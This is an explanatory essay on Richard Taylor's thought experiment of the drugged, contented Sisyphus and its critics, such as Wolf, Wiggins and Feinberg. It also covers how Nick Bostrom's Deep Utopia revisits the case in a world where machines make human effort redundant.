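# Richard Taylor's contented Sisyphus and the meaning of life in Nick Bostrom's solved world

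## What happens in Richard Taylor's version of the Sisyphus myth, and what does he conclude from it?

The contented Sisyphus is a thought experiment about the meaning of life that the American philosopher Richard Taylor (1919–2003) published in 1970. It tests whether a life becomes meaningful if someone makes the person living it want what he is already doing. Taylor took the Greek myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever, and added one detail: the gods also give him a craving to roll stones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about a future in which machines have made human labour obsolete.

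Richard Taylor taught at Brown, Columbia and the University of Rochester, and edited a selection of Schopenhauer's writings. His Sisyphus appears in "The Meaning of Life", the last chapter of *Good and Evil* (1970). One anthology reprints the chapter with a 1967 copyright line, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* cites it under that year, but library records date the book's first edition, from Macmillan, to 1970. In most of the book, Taylor argues against founding ethics on reason. He calls human beings "conative beings", meaning that they want and strive as well as think. Hauptli (2013), in *Richard Taylor's "Value & the Origin of Right & Wrong"*, quotes him as holding that the distinction between good and evil arises because people are like this. Taylor also looks for the meaning of life in the will, which is probably unsurprising given his view of good and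 evil.

### The stone, the pebble, the temple and the drug

The oldest account of the punishment is in Homer's *Odyssey*. In the translation at the Perseus Digital Library, Odysseus, among the dead, watches Sisyphus heave a monstrous stone towards the top of a hill. Each time Sisyphus is about to push it over, its weight turns it back and it rolls down to the plain. Homer names no crime in that passage. Later tellers supplied several, and Taylor uses one of them in *The Meaning of Life*, where Sisyphus had betrayed divine secrets to mortals.

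Taylor knows the version in which the stone never quite gets over the top, but in his own telling it reaches the top and then rolls straight back. So his Sisyphus succeeds at his task again and again, but nothing ever comes of it.

Taylor begins with this picture because he finds a meaningless life easier to imagine than a meaningful one. He reasons that once we have a clear image of a meaningless life, we can find out what would have to change for meaning to appear. He offers two similar images. In one, two people carry a stone (it could equally be a gem) back and forth in a relay that nobody can win. In the other, one gang of prisoners digs an enormous hole, a second gang fills it in and digs a new one, the first gang fills in that one, and so on without end.

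Taylor then removes features of the myth one at a time. Nothing in the story requires Sisyphus to feel pain. The pointlessness doesn't depend on hard labour either. If the stone were a pebble that he carried up without effort, his existence would be just as pointless, and the same is true if he moved a different stone on each trip. Even the endlessness of the work makes it meaningless only in so far as it implies that the work never leads anywhere.

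Taylor thinks Sisyphus's life would have some meaning, however, if the stones stayed at the top and were used to build a beautiful and enduring temple. Somebody might still say that the temple was not worth the trouble, but meaningfulness "would at least have made an appearance".

Next, Taylor takes the temple away and has the gods, as an afterthought, implant in Sisyphus a compulsion to roll stones, perhaps through some substance in his veins. As soon as he gets one stone up, he is restless for the next. Taylor calls the gods' act perverse, because nobody has any reason to want such a thing, and merciful, because Sisyphus now gets exactly what he wants and will never run out of it. To Sisyphus, the punishment looks like an entry to heaven. His desire to roll stones is an engineered desire, one that somebody produces deliberately by altering a mind.

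Taylor at first concludes that the picture of the drugged Sisyphus has gained "not the least shred of meaningfulness". The stones still roll back, and each day is still like every other. The only change is that Sisyphus now embraces his lot, and he does so because of a chemical rather than an argument.

From these cases Taylor takes two senses of the word "meaning". In the first, an activity has a meaning if it has a significant culmination, "some more or less lasting end" that gave it direction. Sisyphus's labor has this kind of meaning only if his stones become a temple. In the second, a life without any such end can still have a meaning for the person who lives it. At first Taylor only hints at this second sense, then turns to the rest of nature.

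### Glow-worms, birds and people

Taylor spends a good part of the chapter on natural history to show that the first picture, the bare hill, is a picture of all life. He starts in the caves of New Zealand, where the luminous tails of worms dot the walls and ceilings with soft light. Each worm lowers a sticky thread, catches an insect and eats it, which keeps the worm going until the next insect. This continues for months. The larva then turns into a tiny winged adult that has no mouth parts to feed with and lives only a day or two. It mates, lays eggs, and often flies into the threads of the next larvae, which eat it. The species has been doing this for millions of years. He also describes cicadas that burrow in the dark for seventeen years for one brief flight, and birds that cross half the globe and come back so that their young may do it again.

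Taylor says people differ from worms because they are aware of their goals and have a history, so no generation exactly repeats the last. But he thinks these differences are smaller than we like to believe. We work towards a goal, reach it, and then pursue another much like it. Most of our work goes into homes and families, and so into producing people who will do the same. He compares a human life to one of Sisyphus' climbs, and each day to a step, except that Sisyphus goes back down for the stone himself, while we leave it to our children.

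Human beings could claim the sort of meaning the temple gives Sisyphus only if their own temples lasted, and they do not. The pyramids have become curiosities. Taylor's best example of such a temple is a ruined farmhouse by a country road, with its hearth, a broken crib, and the remains of a sofa that somebody once paid too much for. He suspects that religions promise a heaven that does not crumble, and that philosophers from Plato onwards have described permanent goods, because people cannot bear how much their lives resemble Sisyphus's.

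But Taylor acknowledges that human lives look like Sisyphus' only if we "disengage our wills" from them and ignore the deep interest each person takes in his own existence. The survey therefore leaves out the one thing that the second sense of meaning depends on.

### The finished temple and the change of verdict

Taylor brings the will back in with a fifth case. This Sisyphus finds rolling stones galling but cares deeply about building a beautiful and lasting temple. After ages of work he finishes it, and can rest and enjoy it for ever. Taylor asks "Now what?" and answers "infinite boredom", because Sisyphus would spend eternity looking at something he can add nothing to. He has escaped the first Sisyphus's nightmare of endless pointless activity, but now faces the hell of endless inactivity.

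| Case | What Sisyphus does | Does anything lasting result? | Does he want to do it? | Taylor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy stone | Rolls a huge stone uphill for ever; it rolls back each time | No | No | Meaningless |
| Pebble | Carries a pebble uphill for ever, without effort | No | No | Just as meaningless |
| Stones that become a temple | Rolls up stones that go into a beautiful, enduring building | Yes | Taylor does not say | Some meaning, even if the result was not worth the labour |
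| Substance in his veins | Rolls the stone exactly as in the first case | No | Yes, insatiably | At first, no added meaning; later, a meaning for him, and perhaps the kind worth having |
| Finished temple | Completes the temple, then contemplates it for ever | Yes | He wanted the temple but hated the rolling; now he has nothing to do | The labour had a point, but the life is now infinitely boring |

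After the fifth case, Taylor goes back to the fourth and decides that he dismissed it too quickly. He now writes that its strange meaning "was perhaps just what we were seeking". This seems to contradict his claim a few pages earlier that the drug did not add a shred of meaning.

Distinguishing the two senses of meaning removes the apparent contradiction. In the "shred" passage Taylor is talking about culmination. The stones roll back, the task never ends and no temple begins to rise, and a drug in Sisyphus' veins cannot change any of that. The drug does change his attitude to the work, and one paragraph earlier Taylor had already described the drugged life as "filled with mission and meaning". So Taylor held both claims all along. Between the two passages, he changes his view of how much each sort of meaning is worth. By the end he believes that nobody could crave the sort the drugged Sisyphus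 lacks.

The finished temple only partly justifies that shift. Sisyphus gets bored because his desire and his work have ended but his life goes on. A mortal builder who died a week after laying the last stone would escape that boredom. Taylor also never considers a Sisyphus who craves the work and whose temples last. The case is good evidence that a lasting result is not enough to make an endless life worth living, but it leaves open whether a lasting result would improve a life that already has the craving. A reader can accept everything Taylor says about boredom and still think that a Sisyphus with the craving would be better off if his temples lasted. Taylor would presumably reply that this is never possible, since nothing people build lasts in the way it would require.

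### Meaning from within

Taylor then revisits his examples, this time taking the will into account. If the family from the ruined farmhouse returned and saw the broken crib, they might well ask what it had all been worth. The question did not trouble them while they lived there, because they were busy with things they cared about. Likewise, the builders of a dead civilisation got meaning from the act of building, not from the survival of what they built. Taylor thinks the glow-worm's endless activity is justified only by its will to pursue it, and that it needs no other justification. He says that giving the migrating birds a warm cage and plenty of food, so that they never had to fly again, would condemn them, "for it is the doing that counts for them".

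Taylor writes that flying those distances is in the birds' veins exactly as rolling stones was in Sisyphus' veins after the gods drugged him. He says much the same of people: a newborn child responds to a will to live that is already in it, and no more asks whether living will be worthwhile than a worm does. On this view Sisyphus is not unusual, because nobody reasoned their way into their deepest wants. Moncavo (2020), *Do desejo à criatividade*, a study of how Taylor's view developed, uses the point to defend him: if an unchosen drive does not make victims of us, we should hesitate before calling Sisyphus one. The point also makes the chapter's last sentence less odd. Taylor concludes there that the meaning of life "is from within us, it is not bestowed from without", although in his own story the gods bestowed the desire. He must mean that a life gets its meaning from the desire of the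 one who lives it, wherever that desire came from. Many of his critics doubt that the desire's origin matters so little.

Subjectivism about meaning is the view that a life is meaningful if the person living it wants or cares about what it contains. Objectivists hold that a meaningful life must have features that are valuable whatever the person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised 2026) counts Taylor's 1970 chapter among the subjectivist works of the mid-twentieth century, when that view was dominant. Taylor had adopted objectivism by the 1980s, and in *The Meaning of Life (III)* (1999) he wrote that a Sisyphus who enjoyed his work because of a drug would gain no meaning from it.

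The subjectivist label fits the 1970 chapter, with two qualifications. First, Taylor does not deny that there is an objective sort of meaning. He describes it, using the temple as his model, and argues that no human life has it. Second, Moncavo reads him as offering the inner sort as more than a consolation for lacking the objective one. The text supports this reading, since he ranks the inner sort above any heaven that people have dreamed of.

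The other qualification is that success hardly matters for the Taylor of 1970. Subjectivists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly puts it, hold that something is meaningful for a person if she sets out to get it and succeeds. For Taylor, each castle a man builds starts to fade as he begins the next, and what counts is that there is a next one and that he has the will to build it. A Sisyphus who got what he wanted and stopped would be in the same position as the Sisyphus who finished his temple and had nothing left to do.

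### Camus's Sisyphus

Taylor's conclusion is about meaning, not happiness. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, he concludes that we would have to think of the drugged Sisyphus as happy, but that is closer to the view of the French writer Albert Camus, whose essay *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942) ends "One must imagine Sisyphus happy." Taylor's claim is harder to accept, since most people would grant that a drug can make a man happy.

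In *The Myth of Sisyphus*, Camus's Sisyphus is a hero because he is conscious. As he walks back down the hill, he knows the whole extent of his wretchedness. The gods intended that knowledge as part of the torture, but he turns it into a victory, because "There is no destiny that cannot be surmounted by scorn." Taylor's contented Sisyphus has nothing to scorn and could roll his stone forever without thinking about his situation. Madigan's *Sisyphus Rocks!* (2013) also contrasts the two philosophers, but it uses a later edition of another Taylor book, *Metaphysics*, in which Sisyphus's life has meaning because he designed the temple himself. The contrast is sharper with Taylor's 1970 version, where Sisyphus is content because the gods drugged him, while Camus's Sisyphus makes his peace with the rock in defiance of the gods.

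## Can an implanted desire make a pointless life meaningful?

### A worthless object

The most common objection to Taylor is that the contented Sisyphus loves something worthless. Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, calls Taylor's character "Sisyphus Fulfilled". She says the original Sisyphus became the standard example of a meaningless life because his task is boring, difficult and futile. The drug stops him finding the task boring, but his work still achieves nothing, and Wolf expects many readers to feel that his life lacks something. His life feels as good to him as it can, so whatever it lacks must be objective.

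Wolf, an American moral philosopher, uses the myth because people dislike judging real lives, or imaginary ones that resemble them. Her other cases include a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand and a woman whose life centres on her goldfish. In *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value*, Evers quotes a longer list that the philosopher Thaddeus Metz collected from the literature, which includes a person who devotes herself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on her head.

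Wolf's own theory is a hybrid view, on which a meaningful life needs both the person's engagement and a worthwhile object. She writes that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", and she insists that the two must be connected. Suppose that Sisyphus, without knowing it, scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community and spread disease. His work now does some good, but he doesn't care about that good, and Wolf can't see that it makes his life any more meaningful.

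Wolf also suggests that the drug may leave Sisyphus worse off. She can imagine only two ways someone could find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either the drug deludes him into seeing something in the work that isn't there, or it dulls his mind until he no longer notices the futility or thinks of better things to do. She finds delusion more plausible, because she thinks being fulfilled by something means seeing it as good independently of oneself. She doubts, for example, that anyone would naturally call lying on a beach fulfilling, even when it is intensely pleasant.

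There seems to be a third possibility: Sisyphus could know that the stone will roll back and that nobody needs it at the top, and like rolling it anyway, as people like crosswords. Wolf would say that he is enjoying himself, which is different from being fulfilled. But Taylor needs only a Sisyphus who has an insatiable desire and gets what he desires, and that requires no belief about the value of stones. This doesn't answer the charge of worthlessness, but it does answer the charge of delusion, unless wanting something, and not just finding it fulfilling, already involves seeing it as good.

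Subjectivists usually reply that nothing has worth unless somebody cares about it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that things become important to us because we love them, and that we don't love them because we first found them valuable. In a reply to Wolf, which Evers quotes, Frankfurt remarked that efforts to make sense of objective value "tend to turn out badly". If Frankfurt is right, Wolf can judge Sisyphus only by a standard that Sisyphus doesn't share.

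Evers shows that doubts about objective value don't support Taylor. Whether a meaningful life needs a worthwhile object is a separate question from what makes an object worthwhile. Someone can think that values depend entirely on people's standards and still judge, by her own standards, that rolling stones is no basis for a meaningful life. Philosophers do the same in ethics. J. J. C. Smart, for example, thought that moral language expresses attitudes, but he was a utilitarian and didn't conclude that an act is right whenever the agent wants to do it.

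The goldfish and copyist examples also don't show that objective values exist, however convincing they are. Wolf admits that she has no theory of objective value and no foolproof way to find out which things have it. Her hypotheses are that useful activities are more likely to have it than useless ones, and that mechanical activities are unlikely to have it. Stone-rolling is both useless and mechanical, but so is much of what people do for fun.

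### How ordinary people judge such lives

Wolf appeals to what most people believe about meaning, a method she takes from Aristotle, so what they do believe matters to her argument. *The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life* (Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson, 2021) reports six experiments, with 2,539 participants in all, on how people judge the meaningfulness of someone else's life. In the first two, participants thought that a person's feelings of interest, engagement and fulfilment added to the meaning of her life, and that objective conditions, such as her effects on others, added to it independently. In the next two, they thought that good feelings made a life more meaningful even when the feelings came from something senseless, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. In the last two, they did not think that people who did morally bad things had meaningful lives, even if those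 people felt fulfilled.

The dictionary copyist closely resembles the contented Sisyphus, and the result is awkward for both Wolf and Taylor. Participants judged the copyist's life somewhat more meaningful because of feelings that, on Wolf's theory, have no fitting object. But they also gave weight to what a life does in the world, which the Taylor of 1970 thought nobody could really crave. A life can be rated more meaningful without being rated meaningful, though, and the copyist may have started from a low base.

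These judgements show how people use the concept of a meaningful life, but they don't settle which theory is true, because most people could be wrong about what gives a life meaning. The phrase "a meaningful life" may also cover two different things. *Can there be overly meaningful lives?* distinguishes objective from subjective meaning and holds that a life can have either without the other. Its example is a depressed Semmelweis, the doctor who found that handwashing prevented childbed fever. If so, Taylor and Wolf could partly be describing different things, though they would still disagree about which one is worth having.

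### What Sisyphus thinks he is doing

Wolf's charge of delusion rested on a claim about fulfilment, but the British philosopher David Wiggins had already made a more general claim about wanting in "Truth, Invention, and the Meaning of Life", a 1976 British Academy lecture that discusses Taylor's Sisyphus. Taylor tells us to look at lives from within, where the will supplies their meaning. Wiggins objects that Taylor doesn't keep to this inner view. From within, a person compares things, hesitates, changes her mind, and looks for something that makes one of them worth choosing, rather than simply obeying a desire she comes across. If she became convinced that the only thing to be said for any of them was that she wanted it, she might well stop wanting it.

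Taylor's own farmhouse example supports this. The family paid too much for a sofa because they thought it would make the house more comfortable and more beautiful, not because they had a will to buy sofas. So Taylor misdescribes the people whose point of view he praises. Wiggins also describes a farmer who grows corn to feed hogs and spends the money from the hogs on land for more corn, without end. The farmer is always pursuing something he wants, yet something has gone wrong with his life. On Taylor's theory, he has nothing to worry about as long as he wants the next field.

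Taylor could reply that we strive for some things without first judging them worthwhile. The newborn child he describes wants to live without asking whether living is worthwhile, and Wiggins's account seems to fit an adult choosing a career better than it fits a hungry man eating. Taylor could also say that things seem worth pursuing only because we want them. In that case the gods' drug would make stone-rolling seem worthwhile to Sisyphus, and he would be in the same position as everybody else.

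Wiggins thinks that we can want a thing because it is good and that it can also be good because beings like us want it, so neither the wanting nor the worth has to come first. Wolf (1998), in *Life, meaning of*, describes Wiggins's account of value as "nonsubjective but anthropocentric". Wiggins compares values with colours. Tomatoes are red only because human eyes work as they do, but a man who takes a drug that makes grass look red to him hasn't turned the grass red. Likewise, if the worth of an activity depends on how human beings in general respond to it, the gods can't make stone-rolling worthwhile by altering one man. It is much less clear whether they could do so by altering everybody.

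Wiggins's argument is better as a criticism of Taylor's account of human psychology than as a proof that anything is worthwhile, since people might need to see worth in what they do and be wrong about it every time. But it weakens Taylor's comparison of human beings with glow-worms, because many people, unlike glow-worms, can't carry on without seeing some point in their lives.

### Craving, wanting and caring

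How closely Sisyphus resembles us also depends on what the gods gave him. In Wolf's retelling, he loves stone-rolling more than anything else. Taylor's own words are harsher. He writes of a "compulsive impulse" and of an "obsession" that rolling a stone appeases only for the moment. Later he calls it a "keen and unappeasable desire", and he describes human beings as having a "deep interest" in what they do. Taylor treats these different states as much the same thing.

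A craving is a felt urge that subsides when one gives in to it and then comes back. Someone can have a craving and wish he didn't, like the addict in one of Frankfurt's examples who hates his addiction and takes the drug anyway. Wanting is broader and can be calm. A woman who wants to catch a train may feel no urge, and she stops wanting to catch it if she learns that it isn't running. Caring, as Frankfurt understands it, involves more than either, because a person who cares about something wants to go on caring about it and would count it as a loss if the concern faded.

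*Two Myths of Sisyphus*, a short story written as a newly discovered Greek manuscript, describes a Sisyphus who is compelled to push the rock but doesn't want to and gets no enjoyment from it. He feels an anxious command in his heart to push, and whenever he decides to rest or walk away, the command brings him straight back. He wonders whether the gods gave him this heart as part of the sentence. The compulsion never leads him to accept his labour, and he eventually does so only because he decides that the punishment is just.

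Taylor's Sisyphus is better off, since he believes he has entered something like heaven. Suppose the gods offer him an antidote to his desire. If he only craved rolling the stone, he might accept, as many smokers would take a pill that ended their wish to smoke. He would presumably refuse, which suggests that he cares. But he can't care about getting the stone to stay at the top, because then he would be miserable every time it rolled down. He must care about the rolling itself, and welcome each failure as a chance to start again. The farmhouse family, by contrast, cared about their children and livestock, which could do well or badly whatever the parents felt. They would hardly have welcomed a cattle plague as a chance to rebuild the herd.

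### Where the desire came from

Many people first object that the desire isn't Sisyphus's own, because the gods put it there. Taylor's answer, that nobody chooses his deepest drives, is good but incomplete. The desire can't be faulty merely because somebody intended it. Parents who fill a house with musical instruments intend their children to love music, and that love is no worse for it. Evolution intends nothing, yet it has left us with a taste for sugar that many people would happily lose.

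Upbringing usually differs from the gods' drug in how the desire arises. A child who learns the piano can hear what is good in the music, and she may give it up at fifteen. Sisyphus can do neither, because only the drug makes him want to roll the stone. The drug also overrides what he wanted before. Evolution can't do that to anyone, because no earlier self existed with other wishes. And the drug leaves him with a single obsession, whereas the drives we are born with are general enough to support thousands of different lives.

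But these are differences of degree. A gentler drug might give a man a liking for music that he could examine, fit in with his other interests, and drop if he got tired of it. It would be hard to say what was wrong with that, especially if he had asked for the drug.

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher best known for his work on law and ethics, wrote "Absurd Self-Fulfillment" (1980) for a volume of essays in Taylor's honour. He argues that a life can be absurd and fulfilling at once. A person fulfils himself by acting out the dispositions that make up his nature, and he can do this in a life that looks pointless from outside. Stone-rolling could therefore fulfil Sisyphus, but only if it belonged to his nature. Feinberg doesn't think fulfilment removes the absurdity, and he recommends that we look at our own lives with a certain irony.

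If Feinberg is right about fulfilment, the gods will struggle to fulfil Sisyphus by changing what he wants. If they add a craving for stones to an otherwise human Sisyphus, most of his capacities go unused, including the cunning with which, in some legends, he chained Death. If they rebuild him until stone-rolling suits every part of him, it becomes doubtful whether the man they meant to punish is still there to enjoy it. Although neither Sisyphus nor Taylor's migrating birds chose their drive, the birds seem better off, perhaps because flying suits their whole nature.

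### A Sisyphus who loves building

Taylor came to prefer the drugged Sisyphus by comparing him with one who hated the labour, finished a single temple, and then had nothing to do for eternity. This comparison changes both the desire and the result. To find out whether the result matters, we should keep the desire the same. Suppose Sisyphus loves building, his temples last, and he starts a new one whenever he finishes the last. He is never bored, because he always has another temple to build, and his work isn't pointless, because the temples remain. Taylor's choice between endless toil and endless boredom therefore leaves out at least this third possibility.

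Most people would presumably rather be the builder than the man who only rolls the stone, although neither lacks desire for his work. If so, results matter to some degree, and Taylor was wrong to write that the meaning the stone-roller lacked "was no meaning that he or anyone could crave".

Taylor could answer that a row of temples is only more of the same. He says that the work would have had a point if it had ever led to anything besides "fresh labors of the same kind". But a finished temple does more than give the builder a reason to start the next one, because people can go and look at it. Taylor would then repeat that no temple lasts for ever, but he never argues that it must for the work to have a point. A temple that stands for a thousand years is still an improvement on a stone that stays up for a second.

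A subjectivist has a better reply than Taylor's. The builder who wants temples and the stone-roller who wants to roll stones both get exactly what they want. We prefer the builder's life because we happen to like temples. On this reply, our preference reflects our own desires and nothing about what gives a life meaning. The reply is consistent, but it differs from the argument about boredom, which Taylor's 1970 chapter uses to show that the will is what matters. The builder's case also supports only part of Wolf's view. It suggests that a worthy object improves a life that already has the desire, but it can't show that a life with the desire and no worthy object has no meaning at all.

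Taylor later moved a long way towards his critics. In "Time and Life's Meaning" (1987) he argued that a meaningful life must show creative power. Landau, in *Perfectionism and Non-Perfectionism in Camus's Myth of Sisyphus*, reports that Taylor called this power "no common possession", because it has to bring forth something that no one else ever has. On the next page Taylor denies that he is praising something only a few people possess, and says that the capacity sometimes turns up in quite mundane things. Landau can't see how to reconcile the two statements. The drugged Sisyphus fails the test on either version, since he makes nothing, and so presumably do the migrating birds. On the strict version most human beings fail it as well. In 1970 Taylor thought the farmhouse family needed no justification beyond their own interest in what they were doing. By his 1987 test, their life is meaningful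 only if running a farm and raising children can count as creative.

Taylor's change of mind doesn't refute his earlier argument. An immortal who finishes his only task still has nothing to do, and the later view is compatible with this because a creator can always begin something new. The later view drops the claim that any activity is enough as long as the person wills it, but it doesn't obviously rule out implanted desires. The gods could have implanted in Sisyphus a love of building and a talent for designing original temples, which would have given him as much creative power as any architect.

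## What is Bostrom's solved world, and what does he use Taylor's Sisyphus for?

In Taylor's thought experiment, gods change what Sisyphus wants. In the future that Nick Bostrom describes in *Deep Utopia*, people can make such changes to themselves, and they have a motive to do so because machines do all the necessary work. The book takes the form of lectures that an older, fictional Bostrom gives over a week, while students interrupt him with questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that Bostrom gives some of his devil's-advocate questions to the students, and Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia* adds that the fiction lets him keep some distance from his own ideas. The views that characters express therefore aren't always the author's.

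### How effort becomes unnecessary

Bostrom assumes that AI development goes well, without arguing that it will. In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), he says that in the book he sets aside the problems of controlling AI, governing its use and treating digital minds decently so that he can ask "What then?" On his web page for the book, he wonders what a greyhound would do with the mechanical lure if he ever caught it. Taylor had asked much the same question about the Sisyphus who finished his temple.

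The first step towards a solved world is technological maturity, which *New Book Summary*, a reader's digest of the book, describes as control over nature close to the maximum possible. If the world also has good government, no practical problems remain, and it is solved. People would still not get everything they wanted. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. One of them will be disappointed however rich everybody becomes.

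Paid work goes next, because in a solved world AI does every job better and more cheaply than people can, which leaves no demand for their labour. Wealth alone doesn't end work. Almost a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would leave people with hardly any need to work, but Bostrom reckons that we work perhaps a quarter less than we did then and have used most of the gain to consume more, much of it to outdo the neighbours. The billionaire with the smaller yacht still wants more money in a solved world, but he can't earn it by working.

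Bostrom calls this condition shallow redundancy. Chace, reviewing the book, reports a few exceptions, since customers might insist that certain jobs go to somebody who is conscious or has moral status. Those jobs would last only until conscious machines arrived. But Bostrom thinks the loss of paid work is a "relatively superficial" problem, since people without jobs can still paint, play sport, cook and talk to their friends. He recommends a culture that teaches them to do such things well, and Matthew Hammerton, in his review of the book (2024), finds that part of the argument persuasive.

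The harder problem is deep redundancy, in which leisure, learning and self-improvement no longer need human effort either. Consider someone who jogs to keep fit. Bostrom imagines nanobots, microscopic machines that would condition her body while she slept. She would then be equally fit whether she jogged or not, so fitness would no longer give her a reason to jog. She might still jog because she likes it, but if she only ever did it for her heart, she would have no reason to continue.

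The same is true of learning. A student puts up with years of grammar because she can't learn to speak the language any other way. If an AI could edit the knowledge straight into her brain, she would no longer need to study, and studying would be the slowest way to learn. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously and devotes a five-page handout to it.

Parenting is the most disturbing of Bostrom's examples, because the machine does the job better and the child is worse off if the parent does it instead. According to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Bostrom imagines an AI nanny that responds perfectly to a child's feelings and even has the right flaws, so a parent who insists on "D.I.Y. parenting" is always doing the child some harm. The jogger who ignores her nanobots wastes only her own time, whereas the parent has lost the old reason for making the effort and gained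 a reason not to. One could reply that a child wants to be loved by these particular parents, and no nanny, however skilled, can give it that. Chace reports that Bostrom has a second argument, which is that even if parenting kept its point, it would take up too little of a very long life to give that life its purpose.

Chace describes deep redundancy as a state in which no task, not even a pastime, is worth a human being's while. The examples show only that one reason for jogging or studying disappears. How much reason is left depends on how far people did these things for their own sake. According to Arena Magazine, Bostrom claims that activities we think of as valuable in themselves often turn out to be valuable in large part as means to something else. That seems true of exercise but less true of gardening.

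A condition is post-instrumental if no practical result requires human effort. Bostrom compares the things we now have to do, like earning the rent and brushing our teeth, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he wonders whether we would turn into "contented pleasure blobs" without these tasks.

Some reviewers doubt that the world could ever be solved. The reviewer at steve.blog (2024) argues that every new idea combines older ones, so the supply of possible ideas grows faster than anyone can use it up. Chace likewise expects each solved problem to reveal several new ones. These are reasonable objections to technological maturity as a forecast, but they do little to show that humans would still be useful, since people would never be the best at solving the new problems. In a passage that steve.blog quotes, Bostrom allows that a changing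 world might never run out of things for artists and scientists to represent, but adds that "other minds and mechanisms would far surpass ours" at representing them.

### Changing what one wants

Technological maturity would also bring autopotency, the ability to change one's own mental states and character at will. Someone who felt useless could get rid of that feeling, or could take up a passion for stamps and drop it days later. Bostrom calls a world in which human nature is this malleable "plastic", and he distinguishes it from the solved world.

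The reviewer at steve.blog thinks that AI will take over human work long before anyone can edit brains precisely, since reverse-engineering a brain is much harder than building an AI of similar complexity, and experiments on human biology are slow and heavily regulated. If so, the first generations without necessary work will have to live with the desires they already have. They would be like Taylor's Sisyphus before the gods changed his desires, but without a task.

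This is a good objection to *Deep Utopia* as a guide to the next few decades, but it matters less if the book is a thought experiment. Bostrom says early on that his utopia can work as a "philosophical particle accelerator", which creates extreme conditions to study what our values consist of. Hammerton accepts the idea but complains that Bostrom never returns to it, so many readers may not see why deep redundancy deserves so much attention.

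### Sisyphus without the gods

Taylor's Sisyphus, whom Bostrom discusses in the book, is content because the gods have given him a desire to roll stones. In the story, only gods could do this, but in a plastic world Sisyphus could give himself the desire by an ordinary procedure. A solved world would also be full of activities like his, because machines would already have moved any stone that needed moving, and rolling one uphill by hand would achieve nothing anyone needed.

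If subjectivism about meaning is true, someone with autopotency can have a meaningful life whenever she likes, even though machines do everything better, because she can make herself want whatever her life contains. Chace writes that subjectivists could get all the meaning they ask for by "simply tweaking your psychology". He adds that such a life might consist of "brawling, stealing, over-eating, drinking and sleeping late", as the American legal scholar Richard Posner warned.

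A more demanding subjectivism doesn't make meaning much harder to get. If meaning requires caring in Frankfurt's sense, and not just wanting, an autopotent person can also give herself the wish to go on caring. If it requires success as well, she can choose to love a task that she can't fail at. To make meaning scarce again, a subjectivist would have to require something beyond the desire itself that no change to her mind could provide on its own, for example that the desire not be engineered or that its object be worth wanting.

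The solved world therefore tests Taylor's conclusion in a way his own chapter did not. A reader in 1970 could agree that the will gives life its meaning and still have a job and a family, with plenty of useful things to want. In the solved world people are no longer useful, but they can adjust their brains to want anything at all. If Taylor is right, the loss of usefulness threatens a person's meaning only until that adjustment is made. A convinced subjectivist will welcome this result. Anyone who finds it too good to be true probably thinks that meaning requires something besides the will.

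Bostrom doesn't appear to be a convinced subjectivist. If he thought that wanting was enough for meaning, he could have ended his discussion of it once he had introduced autopotency. Instead, as Chace and Hammerton both report, he examines at length Thaddeus Metz's theory, on which meaning can't simply be whatever each of us decides it is, and then develops his own. He doesn't seem to be a committed opponent of subjectivism either. The Spectator Australia's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) quotes him, or perhaps his fictional double, as calling his actual views "complicated and uncertain and pluralistic-leaning". He told Clearer Thinking that the book doesn't argue for a thesis and that he wants readers to think the questions through for themselves.

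### Peer's table legs

Bostrom has another example of a man who wants exactly what he is doing. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), exists as software and has rewired himself to delight in woodwork. Chace remembers him carving chair legs, but he makes table legs in the passage that *Complex Novelty* quotes from the novel. He has made 162,329 of them, which fill a warehouse next to his workshop, and he can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand.

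He knows he probably won't get there. His "exoself", a program that adjusts his mind, gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and the next one is overdue. Just before the woodwork he had a passion for higher mathematics. He read every advanced text in the library and contributed several important results to group theory, and it didn't trouble him that the other mathematicians in his world would never hear of them.

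Peer's life answers two complaints about the contented Sisyphus. Peer rewired himself, so nobody forced the desire on him, and the table legs he carves last, whereas Sisyphus's stone always rolls back. Yet most readers will feel that Peer's life is lacking in much the same way as Sisyphus's, and that it would hardly be worse if the warehouse burned down every night. If they're right, Sisyphus's trouble wasn't only that the gods had drugged him or that his results didn't last. Taylor's temple was also beautiful, which Peer's table legs are not.

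The random vocations make sense on a subjectivist view. If any strong desire he can satisfy is good enough, Peer has no reason to choose mathematics over table legs, so he may as well let a program choose at random. Wiggins thought we all look for something that makes one option worth choosing, but Peer has stopped looking for it and is perfectly happy.

Chace says that Bostrom uses Peer to separate boredom from boringness. Boredom is a feeling, and an autopotent person in a plastic world could remove it. Boringness is a feature of an activity or a life, and on Bostrom's view people in such a world could not abolish it. Peer is never bored, but he spends his days making table legs, and no adjustment to his brain makes the 162,330th leg any different from the one before.

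That conclusion holds only if "boring" means more than "boring to the person concerned". One might say, borrowing Wiggins's comparison with colours, that an activity is boring if it would bore most people. Peer's life would then be boring whatever he feels, because he has altered only himself. But in a plastic world everybody could make the same alteration, and it would then be unclear whose reactions should count. Bostrom seems to mean something that depends less on us. In a passage that steve.blog quotes, he predicts that "objective interestingness" will probably peak around the arrival of machine superintelligence, might stay very high for a decade or so, and will then sink far below even the most stagnant periods of history, because the most important discoveries may already have been made. The reviewer calls the prediction "patently false", arguing that ideas never run out.

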